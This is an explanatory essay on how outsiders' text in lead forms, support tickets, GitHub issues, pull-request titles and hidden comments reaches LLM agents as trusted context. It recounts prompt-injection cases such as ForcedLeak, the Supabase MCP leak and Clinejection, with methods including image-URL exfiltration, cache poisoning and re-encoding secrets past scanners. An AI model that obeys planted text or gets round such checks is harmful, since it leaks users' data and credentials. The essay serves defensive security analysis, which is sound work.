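# How low-trust public contributions become trusted context for AI systems

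## What it means for an AI system to trust a text

A public contribution is text or data that an outsider can place in a system with little or no vetting. Examples include sales enquiries typed into a web form, support tickets, wiki edits, comments on code and ordinary web pages. Conventional software stores such text and shows it to people. Products built on large language models also read it and act on it, for example by summarising a ticket, answering a question from a wiki page, or changing the code that a comment is about. At some point before it acts, the system stops treating the text as an outsider's, often without anyone having decided that it should.

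### How a text reaches the model

A language model produces its output one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. The *context* is everything a system gives the model to read before the next output. It usually starts with the system prompt, standing instructions that the product's developer writes and most users never see. The user's request and the earlier turns of the conversation follow. The software may then add documents or web pages it has looked up (retrieval), results from other programs, and notes saved in an earlier session (agent memory).

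An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as reading files, querying databases or sending messages. The model does not run the tool itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result goes into the context for the next step. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace a simple case at Google DeepMind. A user asks for a summary of unread email, the model calls the mail program, and the messages come back. Everyone who has written to that user has now written part of the context. The next step is

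$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the request, $d_{priv}$ the private data in the context, $x_{adv}$ whatever an attacker planted in the mail, and $y$ the output, which may be another tool call. The model receives only the combined text.

Text can also reach a model through training. A developer uses training text to adjust the model's internal parameters, so the text's influence carries into every later conversation, though users can't see the text or delete it. Text in the context affects only the outputs that the model produces while it is there. The same web page can reach a model both ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 lists public internet text among the training data, some of it collected by the company's own web crawler, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The model can also use a browser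 to read the current version of a page. If the owner corrects the page, the next reader gets the correction, but a model trained on the old version keeps what it learned until someone retrains or replaces it.

### Trust as permitted influence

From here on, a *trusted* text is one that a system allows to influence consequential actions or answers. The word describes how the system behaves, not whether the text deserves trust. Everyday usage conflates trust with several other things.

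One of them is truth. A customer's complaint that a parcel arrived broken may be perfectly accurate, and the shop may still not want the complaint alone to trigger a refund. Knowing the author is another. A company can be certain that an email came from its regular supplier without wanting the supplier's emails to change the bank details in its payment system. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, puts it, authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". Nor is trust secrecy: a sales assistant relies completely on a price list that anybody can download, while a confidential recruitment folder consists largely of documents that strangers wrote. (Information-flow control, which attaches rules to data, keeps separate labels for influence and for secrecy.)

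*Promotion* is the step at which a system starts treating text from a low-trust source as trusted. It often happens by default. For example, a web enquiry becomes a row in the customer database, and the software that reads the database treats every row as the company's own record. *Endorsement* is deliberate promotion after a stated check, as when a maintainer reads a stranger's code change and accepts it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that endorsement holds for a defined purpose. A maintainer who approves a spelling correction has not agreed to let its author choose where the project sends its passwords.

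### Obeying a text and believing it

A system can give text two kinds of authority. It may obey the text as an instruction, or rely on it as fact. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it wants the model to obey that line. The example can be extended to a candidate who invents a degree, which only requires the model to accept the claim as fact.

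A false product claim works like the invented degree. Suppose a web page falsely states that a kettle has a ten-year guarantee, and a shopping assistant recommends that kettle to a user who asked for the most durable one. The assistant did what the user asked, and the page contained no command to detect.

False evidence can misdirect actions as well as answers. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, with Bob's address in the meeting notes. In the attack it describes, planted instructions make a model extract the wrong address. But anyone able to edit the notes could replace the address without planting any instructions. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker while following the user's request.

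In practice the two kinds of authority overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It resembled a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but included a claim that the recipient's assistant already had authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. The attack worked half the time with a user request that invited the assistant to read every relevant email. The claim of authorisation is a statement of fact, but a system that believes it will go on to follow the email's instructions. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

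On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would instead follow directions inside the sentence. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for this kind of attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In those demonstrations, the person typing was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion engines, and listed places to plant the instructions, including web pages, social media posts, code repositories and email. It also covered attacks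 that manipulate a model's summaries, and attacks that persist because the model copies the planted text into its memory.

### Why a model cannot reliably keep data apart from instructions

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for, say, a username. Programmers can reliably prevent it by writing the query with an empty slot. The database engine then treats whatever fills the slot as data, even if it looks like a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The argument for that pessimism rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

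Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the sources as "glued together". Developers mark where each source begins and ends, with tags around outside content or markers for whose turn it is, but the model reads those marks as part of its input.

Nothing inside a language model enforces the marked boundary between instructions and data. A processor can block the execution of memory that the operating system has set aside for data, but a language model has no equivalent safeguard because it uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. Separate input fields do not help if the model behind them works this way. An early OpenAI model accepted "instruction" and "input" as two parameters, and attacks through the input still worked.

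Developers therefore rely on training. They reward the model for following the user and ignoring commands in retrieved text, which makes it less likely to obey planted commands but does not guarantee that it won't. Shi and colleagues found that such training need not make a model worse at its ordinary work. They also point out that nobody can list every possible attack, so a model that resists the known ones may still fail against a new one.

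*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. If a user asks it to connect a program to a payment service, it must do what the service's documentation tells developers to do. A blanket rule against obeying retrieved text would block that work, so training has to teach the agent to judge which instructions it should follow, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement.

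A model may resist nearly every attack even though nothing guarantees that it will resist them all, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean that attacks usually succeed. Whether the guarantee matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would work at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

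### How far training has moved the odds

There is good evidence that models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark by the security-testing company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For most models from other developers, the success rate with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate test, which Anthropic commissioned. With the product's safeguards on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without them, the average success rate was 0.09%.

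Both tests used attacks prepared in advance against other models. Attackers who can practise on the task do far better. Anthropic's system card describes an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then tested against Fable 5.1 with 200 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 18 when Fable 5.1 was protected by probes, which scan incoming content for planted instructions. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive because a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair caveat, but someone attacking a widely sold product can buy a copy and practise on it.

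About 9% of attempts without probes succeeded. If that rate had applied evenly across scenarios, none would have survived 200 tries, but nine did, so some tasks must be far more exposed than others. More capable models are not always more resistant, since the same attacker broke only 7 scenarios against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Shi and colleagues had already observed that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack. Adding training examples doesn't reliably help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents trained on more injection attacks became easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

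OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams (Fortune, 2025). Businesses manage even though their clerks can fall for scams. However, a scam that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas a message that works on a model can work on every copy that reads it. These figures all measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, not how often it believes a false claim, such as a false guarantee on a kettle.

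### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The harm a successful attack does depends on what the model can do. Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a privileged program that someone without its privileges manages to misuse. A support agent that can open any customer's file becomes one when a ticket from one customer induces it to fetch another customer's file, which the ticket's author could not have opened directly. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to limit the harm confusion can do. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the powers one would give a stranger. Following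 this rule makes an email assistant less useful, because people want one precisely so that it can act on their mail.

Willison's *lethal trifecta*, from June 2025, is the combination that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data is enough to send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Vendors have usually chosen to remove the outward channel, since an agent without private data or outside content is not much use.

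Blocking the channel through which data could be stolen does not prevent false answers. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests, but planted text could still affect the accuracy of a response, according to the company's help page, which Willison quotes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The trifecta also leaves out damage that involves no theft, such as a deleted file or an undeserved refund. OpenAI covers those cases with two broader terms. A *source* is a means by which an attacker influences the system, and a *sink* is an action through which data has an effect.

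The routes from source to sink differ mainly in who can write the text, where it is stored, and what its eventual reader can do. The last column lists typical powers, but a particular product may grant more or fewer.

| Route | Who can write | Where the text is stored | Who reads it | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead forms and support tickets | Anyone who can reach the form | Customer database or ticket queue | A sales or support agent, often when an employee asks about the record | Looking up other customers' records, sending replies, issuing refunds |
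| Code comments, issues and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | Code repository or issue tracker | A coding agent working for a maintainer, or an automated build job | Reading private code and credentials, running commands, changing software |
| Wiki edits and web pages | Wiki editors and anyone who runs a website | The wiki or site, and search indexes | A search assistant or browsing agent | Shaping the answer a user sees, sometimes acting in the user's accounts |
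| Scraped training data | Anyone who publishes on the open web | Training datasets, then the model's parameters | The model during training | No tools at that stage, but influence on later outputs for every user |
| Agent memory | The author of any document or page the agent reads | The agent's saved notes | The same agent in later sessions | Whatever the user has allowed in those sessions |

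## Lead forms and support tickets: outside text that becomes an internal record

A company that deals with the public has to let strangers write to it through sales forms and help desks, and software saves whatever arrives so that staff can find it later. *Promotion by storage* occurs when a stranger's text enters a company database this way and someone with more access rights than its author later reads it as company data. Nobody has to break in or approve anything. The database software checks what the reader may see, but not who wrote the text.

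Outside text in internal records did little harm when only people read it, because an employee would recognise an odd enquiry as odd. An AI agent that opens the same record can usually open many others too, and a sentence in the enquiry may influence what the agent does with them.

### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry that collects email addresses

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, where sales teams keep their contacts and deals. Its Agentforce platform lets businesses build agents that work on those records. In September 2025 the security company Noma published a method, which it called ForcedLeak, for stealing contacts through Agentforce. The forum user Nytro reposted Noma's report in full (*ForcedLeak*, 2025).

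Noma's researchers got in through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature for making web forms. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that people such as conference attendees fill in the form, and Salesforce saves their answers in the CRM as a "lead", a possible customer. The researchers switched the feature on and looked for a field with enough room for their text. The first name and company fields allowed 40 characters each, and the last name and email fields allowed 80. The description field allowed 42,000, enough for several thousand words. They typed a numbered list of requests into it, under the name Alice Bob.

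Nothing happened until someone playing the employee asked Agentforce to check Alice Bob's lead, answer her questions and draft an email to her with the results. The agent fetched the record, found requests that included how many leads the company had and what their email addresses were, and looked up the answers. The employee's instruction to answer the lead's questions had let a stranger choose what the agent looked up.

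The last instruction was for the agent to end its message with a picture whose URL contained the email addresses it had found. Software displays a picture by requesting it from the server at its URL, so that request sent the email addresses to whoever ran the server, which in the test was Noma.

Salesforce defended against this by letting its pages load images only from a list of approved domains. One of these had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The list still treated the domain as Salesforce's own, much as the CRM treated the description as the company's own record.

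Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, and Noma went public on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that by then Salesforce had recovered the domain and restricted the addresses to which agents could send output. Noma first rated the severity at 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scale, and later raised it to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak in a set-up they controlled, and their report names no victims.

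Once the agent copied the description into its context, nothing there showed that a visitor had written it. Until then, the text was in a field that only the web form had filled. A single label on the whole lead would not have preserved that information, because sales staff edit leads, and the phone number may be an employee's correction while the description is still the visitor's. Each field needs its own label. The one for the description would state that an unidentified visitor typed the text into the web form on a given day, and the software that decides whether the agent may look up other leads or load a picture would need to receive it.

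### The Supabase ticket: a leak in which every step was allowed

Supabase provides databases to software developers, many of whom work alone. Developers can connect an agent to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to outside tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could misuse that connection through a support ticket. Willison (2025) recounts the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets, and one of them contains instructions for the agent. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three roles involved and the database rights each has.

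| Role | Rights in the database | Part in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Open a ticket, write messages in it, see the replies | Wrote the message with the instructions |
| Support worker | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables | None |
| Developer's agent | Read and change every table | Read the ticket, then read a table of secret keys and posted its contents in the ticket |

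The agent ran two database queries to carry out the customer's request. The first read the table of integration tokens, the keys one online service uses to log in to another. The second added the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the customer could see by reloading the ticket page.

Each of these operations was permitted. The customer was allowed to write in the ticket and see replies, and the agent was allowed to read any table and add a message. The database verified which role was connected each time, but it could not check whose words had led to the query.

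Supabase databases have a finer control, row-level security, which determines the rows each role can see or change. Pomerium writes that the agent bypassed it. Supabase objects to that word in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that the rules stayed fully enforced and the agent ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the rules were enforced for every role they covered, but the agent's key was exempt by design.

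The ticket was meant for the support worker, and an agent with her access rights could not have read the keys, even if the message had completely fooled it. But the developer opened the same ticket using credentials that gave full access.

Unlike in ForcedLeak, the model had clear evidence of where the text came from, because the developer had asked for support tickets, which customers write. Supabase had also begun to wrap query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them. A Supabase engineer wrote on the discussion forum Hacker News (unrelated to the news site The Hacker News) that the company had added the warning a few weeks before the demonstration became public, and that the attack had stopped working since, even on weaker models. If so, the published attack was already out of date, though the engineer called the warning a mitigation and said the underlying problem remained.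 Supabase wrote in September that such measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

So a note about a message's origin is only advice if nothing but the model reads it. To prevent the leak for certain, the system would have had to pass each message's sender to ordinary software that could refuse the next query. General Analysis staged the scenario itself, and as of September 2025 Supabase knew of no reports of customers losing data through MCP.

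### The Atlassian service desk, and a ticket that changed systems

On 19 June 2025, a few weeks before the Supabase demonstration, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks described a similar attack in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*. The attack targets Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer handles it with a Claude model connected to Atlassian's MCP server, which had launched the month before. The instructions make the model fetch internal data and write it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* notes that this outsider could be anonymous.

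The Atlassian attack differs from the Supabase one mainly in whose access it uses. In the Supabase case, the damage came through a developer's master key, not the support worker's access, and the developer could have replaced that key with a weaker one. The Atlassian attack uses the support engineer's own access, much of which she needs for her job, so removing excess privileges would help less. Unlike ForcedLeak, it also needs no server or lapsed domain to get the data out, because help desks already send replies to outsiders.

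The evidence is also thinner. Waizel and colleagues published a video and a description of a proof of concept, but they did not say how often the attack worked and reported no real victims. Their employer sells a product for blocking such tool calls. Atlassian told customers that connecting AI tools to its products was their own choice, and advised them to grant as little access as possible and have people approve changes. Willison, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything. He doubted that it could fix much, because he considers a server that combines all three parts of his lethal trifecta insecure by design.

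In all three cases, an agent read the text in the system where the outsider had left it, but often the text moves to another system first. Many companies have Zendesk, another help-desk product, turn incoming support emails into issues in Jira, where engineers track their work. In the summer of 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrated an attack along this path, in which a developer asks Cursor to look at a Jira issue that began as a stranger's email. Willison (2025) reports in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that, at least some of the time, the agent followed instructions disguised inside an error report and sent a secret key from the developer's files to an outside website.

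Cursor replied that the problem was known, and that users should connect only to MCP servers with access to trusted content. But an engineer's own issue tracker looks trusted because it is full of notes from colleagues, and converting the email into an issue had put the stranger's words among them. To keep them distinct, the conversion software would have to record the original sender in a field of the new issue that later software can check, and every further conversion would have to preserve that field.

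### Sales and service agents in 2026

The attacks so far took effect only when an employee asked a question, but some customer-service agents answer the public without an employee's involvement. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how Zenity built a replica of one such agent, which the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An email was enough to make the replica send back customer data. The article expresses distrust of security researchers' reports, which it says companies often overhype, but calls this one sobering. Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025) reports that Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

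In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, disclosed two similar flaws. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that one again began with a public Agentforce lead form, and that the agent emailed CRM data out. The other, which had a severity score of 7.5, began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Text typed into the form could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Claw Times reports that Capsule told Microsoft about this flaw on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

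The first of these flaws suggests that text from a lead form could still steer the agent after the ForcedLeak repairs, which controlled which web addresses an agent's output could reach. Seven months after ForcedLeak became public, researchers described the same kind of form being used to steal the same kind of data, which left by a different route. The danger also extends beyond theft. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 list Agentforce actions that the company thought risky enough to require a person's confirmation, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and changing a customer's contact details.

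There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft from a real company through a lead form or support ticket that an agent read. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, states that attackers exploited the April flaws in practice, but a model wrote that passage and it names no victim. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) presents the same flaws as researchers' findings.

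Thieves have stolen support tickets without going through an AI agent. Tech Jack Solutions lists Hims & Hers Health, ManoMano and Crunchyroll among the companies whose Zendesk tickets the criminal group ShinyHunters took using hijacked employee logins. As long as such logins are easy to get, thieves have little need to trick an agent. But theft through an agent would be easy to miss, because the access logs would show an authorised account reading records it was entitled to read, possibly months after the hostile text arrived. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

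### Hard cases

The definition of promotion by storage is clear enough when a form writes straight into a database, but less so when a support worker copies a customer's ticket into an internal document about a recurring fault. She includes the text as an example of what customers say, without vouching for its claims or any instructions in it. Still, her decision to keep it resembles endorsement, and the document's edit history lists her as the author of the pasted text. This is the Zendesk conversion done by hand. The text loses its origin because an ordinary paste copies the words without the ticket number. A quotation linked to the ticket would preserve that origin.

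If an employee retells the ticket in her own words, planted commands probably won't carry over, but a false statement might. For example, a customer's claim that a manager has already agreed to a refund may end up in the company's notes in the employee's wording. A link to the ticket would let readers see that the customer's word is the only evidence of the agreement.

A hostile ticket can also come from a verified customer's account. Waizel and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over the email account of a business partner that is allowed to submit feature requests, then submits one containing hidden instructions. When a product manager later uses an agent to answer the request, the agent adds a comment to every open issue, with a link to a fake internal page. A tester sees the link in the company's own tracker and clicks it.

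The record of origin would correctly name the partner's account here, even though someone else was using it. Even a genuine partner should not be posting comments on every issue. Promotion by storage therefore depends on the gap between the author's rights and the reader's, not on whether the author is unknown. A verified name is useful because it lets the system look up the author's rights. An agent may reasonably open a customer's own order at her request once she has proved who she is, but the same request should not make it open anyone else's.

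The rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading would deal with that case. It becomes awkward when a model summarises ten tickets from ten customers, one of them hostile. A commenter on Hacker News spelled out what the rule implies for several authors: each new text may narrow the agent's rights further, to what the agent and every author so far have in common. In symbols,

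$$R_{after} = R_{agent} \cap R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_{10}$$

where $R_{agent}$ is the set of things the agent could do at the start and $R_1$ to $R_{10}$ are the rights of the ten customers. No customer may read another's ticket. Once the agent has read the first, it has lost the right to open the second, and it can't write the summary at all.

The company could load all ten tickets first and then cut the agent's rights. The agent could then write the summary without the hostile ticket triggering other actions. But the model had all ten tickets in its context as it wrote each sentence, so the hostile one may still have affected what the summary says about the other nine. If the software saves the summary under the employee's name, it turns ten strangers' texts into one internal document. Outsiders wrote all ten tickets, so the summary should count as an outsider's text too, and nobody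 needs to identify the hostile ticket to label the summary correctly.

The commenter also suggested keeping texts from different people in separate contexts. A model could summarise each ticket separately, and ordinary software could then join the ten summaries, each with its ticket number. The hostile ticket could then distort only its own summary. However, no single run of the model would process all the tickets, so the model could not detect that six of the ten customers were describing the same fault.

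## Code comments, issues and pull requests: outside text that reaches a build system

A hostile sales enquiry usually sits in a database until an employee asks an agent about it. On a software project, a stranger's post can start an agent without an employee's involvement, and the agent may run on a machine that holds the project's passwords.

### How a stranger's post starts a privileged program

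Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a shared folder with a record of every change, and many host it on GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an *issue* to report a bug or ask for a feature. To propose a specific change, a contributor makes a copy of the repository (a fork), edits the copy, and opens a *pull request*, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the edits into the original. The code also contains *comments*, notes that programmers write for one another. They have no effect when the program runs, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the code.

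GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automating a project's routine tasks. Maintainers write a *workflow*, a file that lists what to do after a given event, such as running the tests on each new pull request. When that event occurs, Microsoft explains, GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, which may receive cloud passwords, keys for paid services and the tokens used to publish the software. Because the workflow does the project's work, its permissions come from the maintainers' settings and aren't reduced when a stranger's post triggers it.

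Many projects now put an agent in the workflow to sort new issues or review pull requests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code action (an action is a ready-made workflow component), 2,200 that mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mention Google's. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. But an agent needs at least one secret, the API key for its model, so projects that want every outside contribution reviewed automatically tend to choose a different trigger that makes secrets available.

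Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 AI workflows for ways an outsider's text could steer the agent or a later step, and confirmed 496 exploitable cases. That is a small share, but the actions used to build such workflows offer little protection. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions the team examined had a setting for who may start them. Some of the routes run through the agent's output. In a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, a model read each new issue and chose labels for it, and an ordinary script then applied whatever labels the model returned. The issue's author could therefore influence what the script did, even though the script didn't read the issue.

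### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that its makers say has more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started a Claude model whenever someone opened an issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the model could run commands on the machine running the workflow. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt, among the maintainers' instructions.

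In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes writing a title that looked like an error notice and told the model to install a helper package before carrying on. The package's address named Cline's repository, but GitHub also serves changes from forks under the original project's address, so the files could have come from anyone. Installing a package can run a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and the model installed the package in every attempt.

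The job that sorted issues could read the code and write to issues, but it held no publishing credentials. However, it shared a cache, which stores downloaded components for later jobs to reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. Willison points out that different workflows can use the same cache names. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache passes 10 gigabytes. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save other files under the same names. The nightly job looked up its components by name and would have run whatever files were stored under those names.

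This is another case of promotion by storage, this time involving program files instead of a customer's message. The nightly job accepted the files because they were in the project's own cache, and a cache entry's name did not show which job had written it. The nightly job had three publishing tokens, two for extension marketplaces and one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. All three could publish Cline's production versions as well as the nightly ones.

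Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and, after several messages went unanswered, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. According to its *Postmortem* (2026), Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page then listed no active tokens although the exposed one still worked. Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

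At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the advisory in the vulnerability database OSV, the only change was an added line that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity noticed that version 2.3.0 lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases had carried. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Its headline treats each download as a separate machine, though one machine can download a package more than once.

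### What is known about the theft

Khan's demonstration shows that an attacker could have used an issue title to reach the publishing tokens, but not that anyone did. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public archives of GitHub activity and found an attempt on the real repository, made twelve days before Khan published.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A title could make the agent run an outsider's code | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository |
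| Someone posted such a title on Cline's real repository on 28 January | The issue is deleted, but Bargury recovered its title from an archive |
| Someone tampered with the cache | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that Khan recognised from a tool Khan had published |
| The tampering exposed the npm token | Inference from the method and the dates |
| An unauthorised person used that token on 17 February | Cline confirms it |

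Bargury links the January issue to the February release with "high confidence". Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" whoever had exploited the flaw, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". Cline's account explains what an attacker could have done with the workflow but does not identify a thief. This chain of events is the most likely explanation, especially because an anonymous correspondent told Khan on 10 February that they had working npm credentials for Cline. However, the sources do not include a log of the token leaving the runner.

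Bargury suspects a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, since the added package was harmless and the account's owner had probed another company's test repository from the same account a day earlier. The owner probably learned the method from Khan's test copy, which had been public since early January. The owner closed the issue after about five minutes and retitled it "user error". A maintainer who looked later would have seen nothing unusual, but the workflow ran as soon as an issue was opened.

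### Comments that people cannot see

Cline's settings were permissive, but products from larger companies had the same weakness. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described a method called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case the attacker posts on GitHub, the agent reads the post, and the stolen credentials come back through GitHub, so the attacker needs no outside server.

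In Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Claude's review tool copied a pull request's title into its prompt, and a hostile title made the agent publish the project's keys as though they were a security finding. In the Gemini attack, the instructions were in an issue and its comments. A press report on ThreatCluster says the researchers added a section falsely marked as trusted content. The model had no other evidence of whether the content was trusted, so a stranger could get a comment treated as trusted by writing a heading above it.

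Copilot acted only after a person assigned it an issue, but that person had no fair chance to judge what the issue contained. GitHub lets authors put notes in a post that are hidden when the page is displayed. Guan filed an issue with a harmless visible request and instructions in a hidden note. A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only the request, while the model received both. The maintainer had therefore approved only the visible text, even though assigning an issue looks like endorsing all of it.

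GitHub had added three protections around Copilot that do not depend on the model's judgement. It removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent ran, scanned outgoing code for recognisable keys, and restricted network connections. Guan bypassed all three. The secrets remained in neighbouring processes, a simple re-encoding hid them from the scanner, and because the agent's job required saving files to GitHub, it could send the secrets out that way. GitHub called the exposure a known architectural limitation, and Anthropic replied that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

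These were researchers' demonstrations, but similar text was already appearing in public projects. In June 2026 Microsoft reported injection attempts against AI workflows from several vendors. One issue contained instructions in a hidden note like Guan's. Another was posted in a fork of a large documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests. The issue posed as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the agent step-by-step instructions for editing a page. The agent opened a pull request that added an invisible image tag. If anyone had merged the pull request, the tag would have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen the tokens that kept them logged in.

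Microsoft believes the author was using the fork to find out which texts work. So there is evidence of active testing, but not of harm to the site's readers. The case also shows how an outsider's request, filed as an issue, can become a code change proposed by the project's own bot. A reviewer who saw the bot's name on the pull request would have had to trace the request back to the issue to learn that a stranger had dictated the edit.

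### An identity that proved less than the software assumed

An obvious precaution is to start the agent only for people the project already trusts. Anthropic's Claude Code action checked whether the account that triggered an event had write access to the repository. RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the action skipped this check and approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]".

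GitHub gives that ending to GitHub Apps, programs that act under their own identity. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to post on the target project. Treating apps as approved by an administrator had seemed reasonable because administrators install apps on their repositories and choose what each may do.

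The name was genuine and proved that the author was an app, since GitHub would not have given it to an ordinary user. But the software needed to check whether this project had given the app permission to change its code, which the name did not show. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), a guide to the action, had stated that apps and bots could not start it by default. One of the action's two modes enforced this by also checking that the account belonged to a person, but the mode for automated tasks did not.

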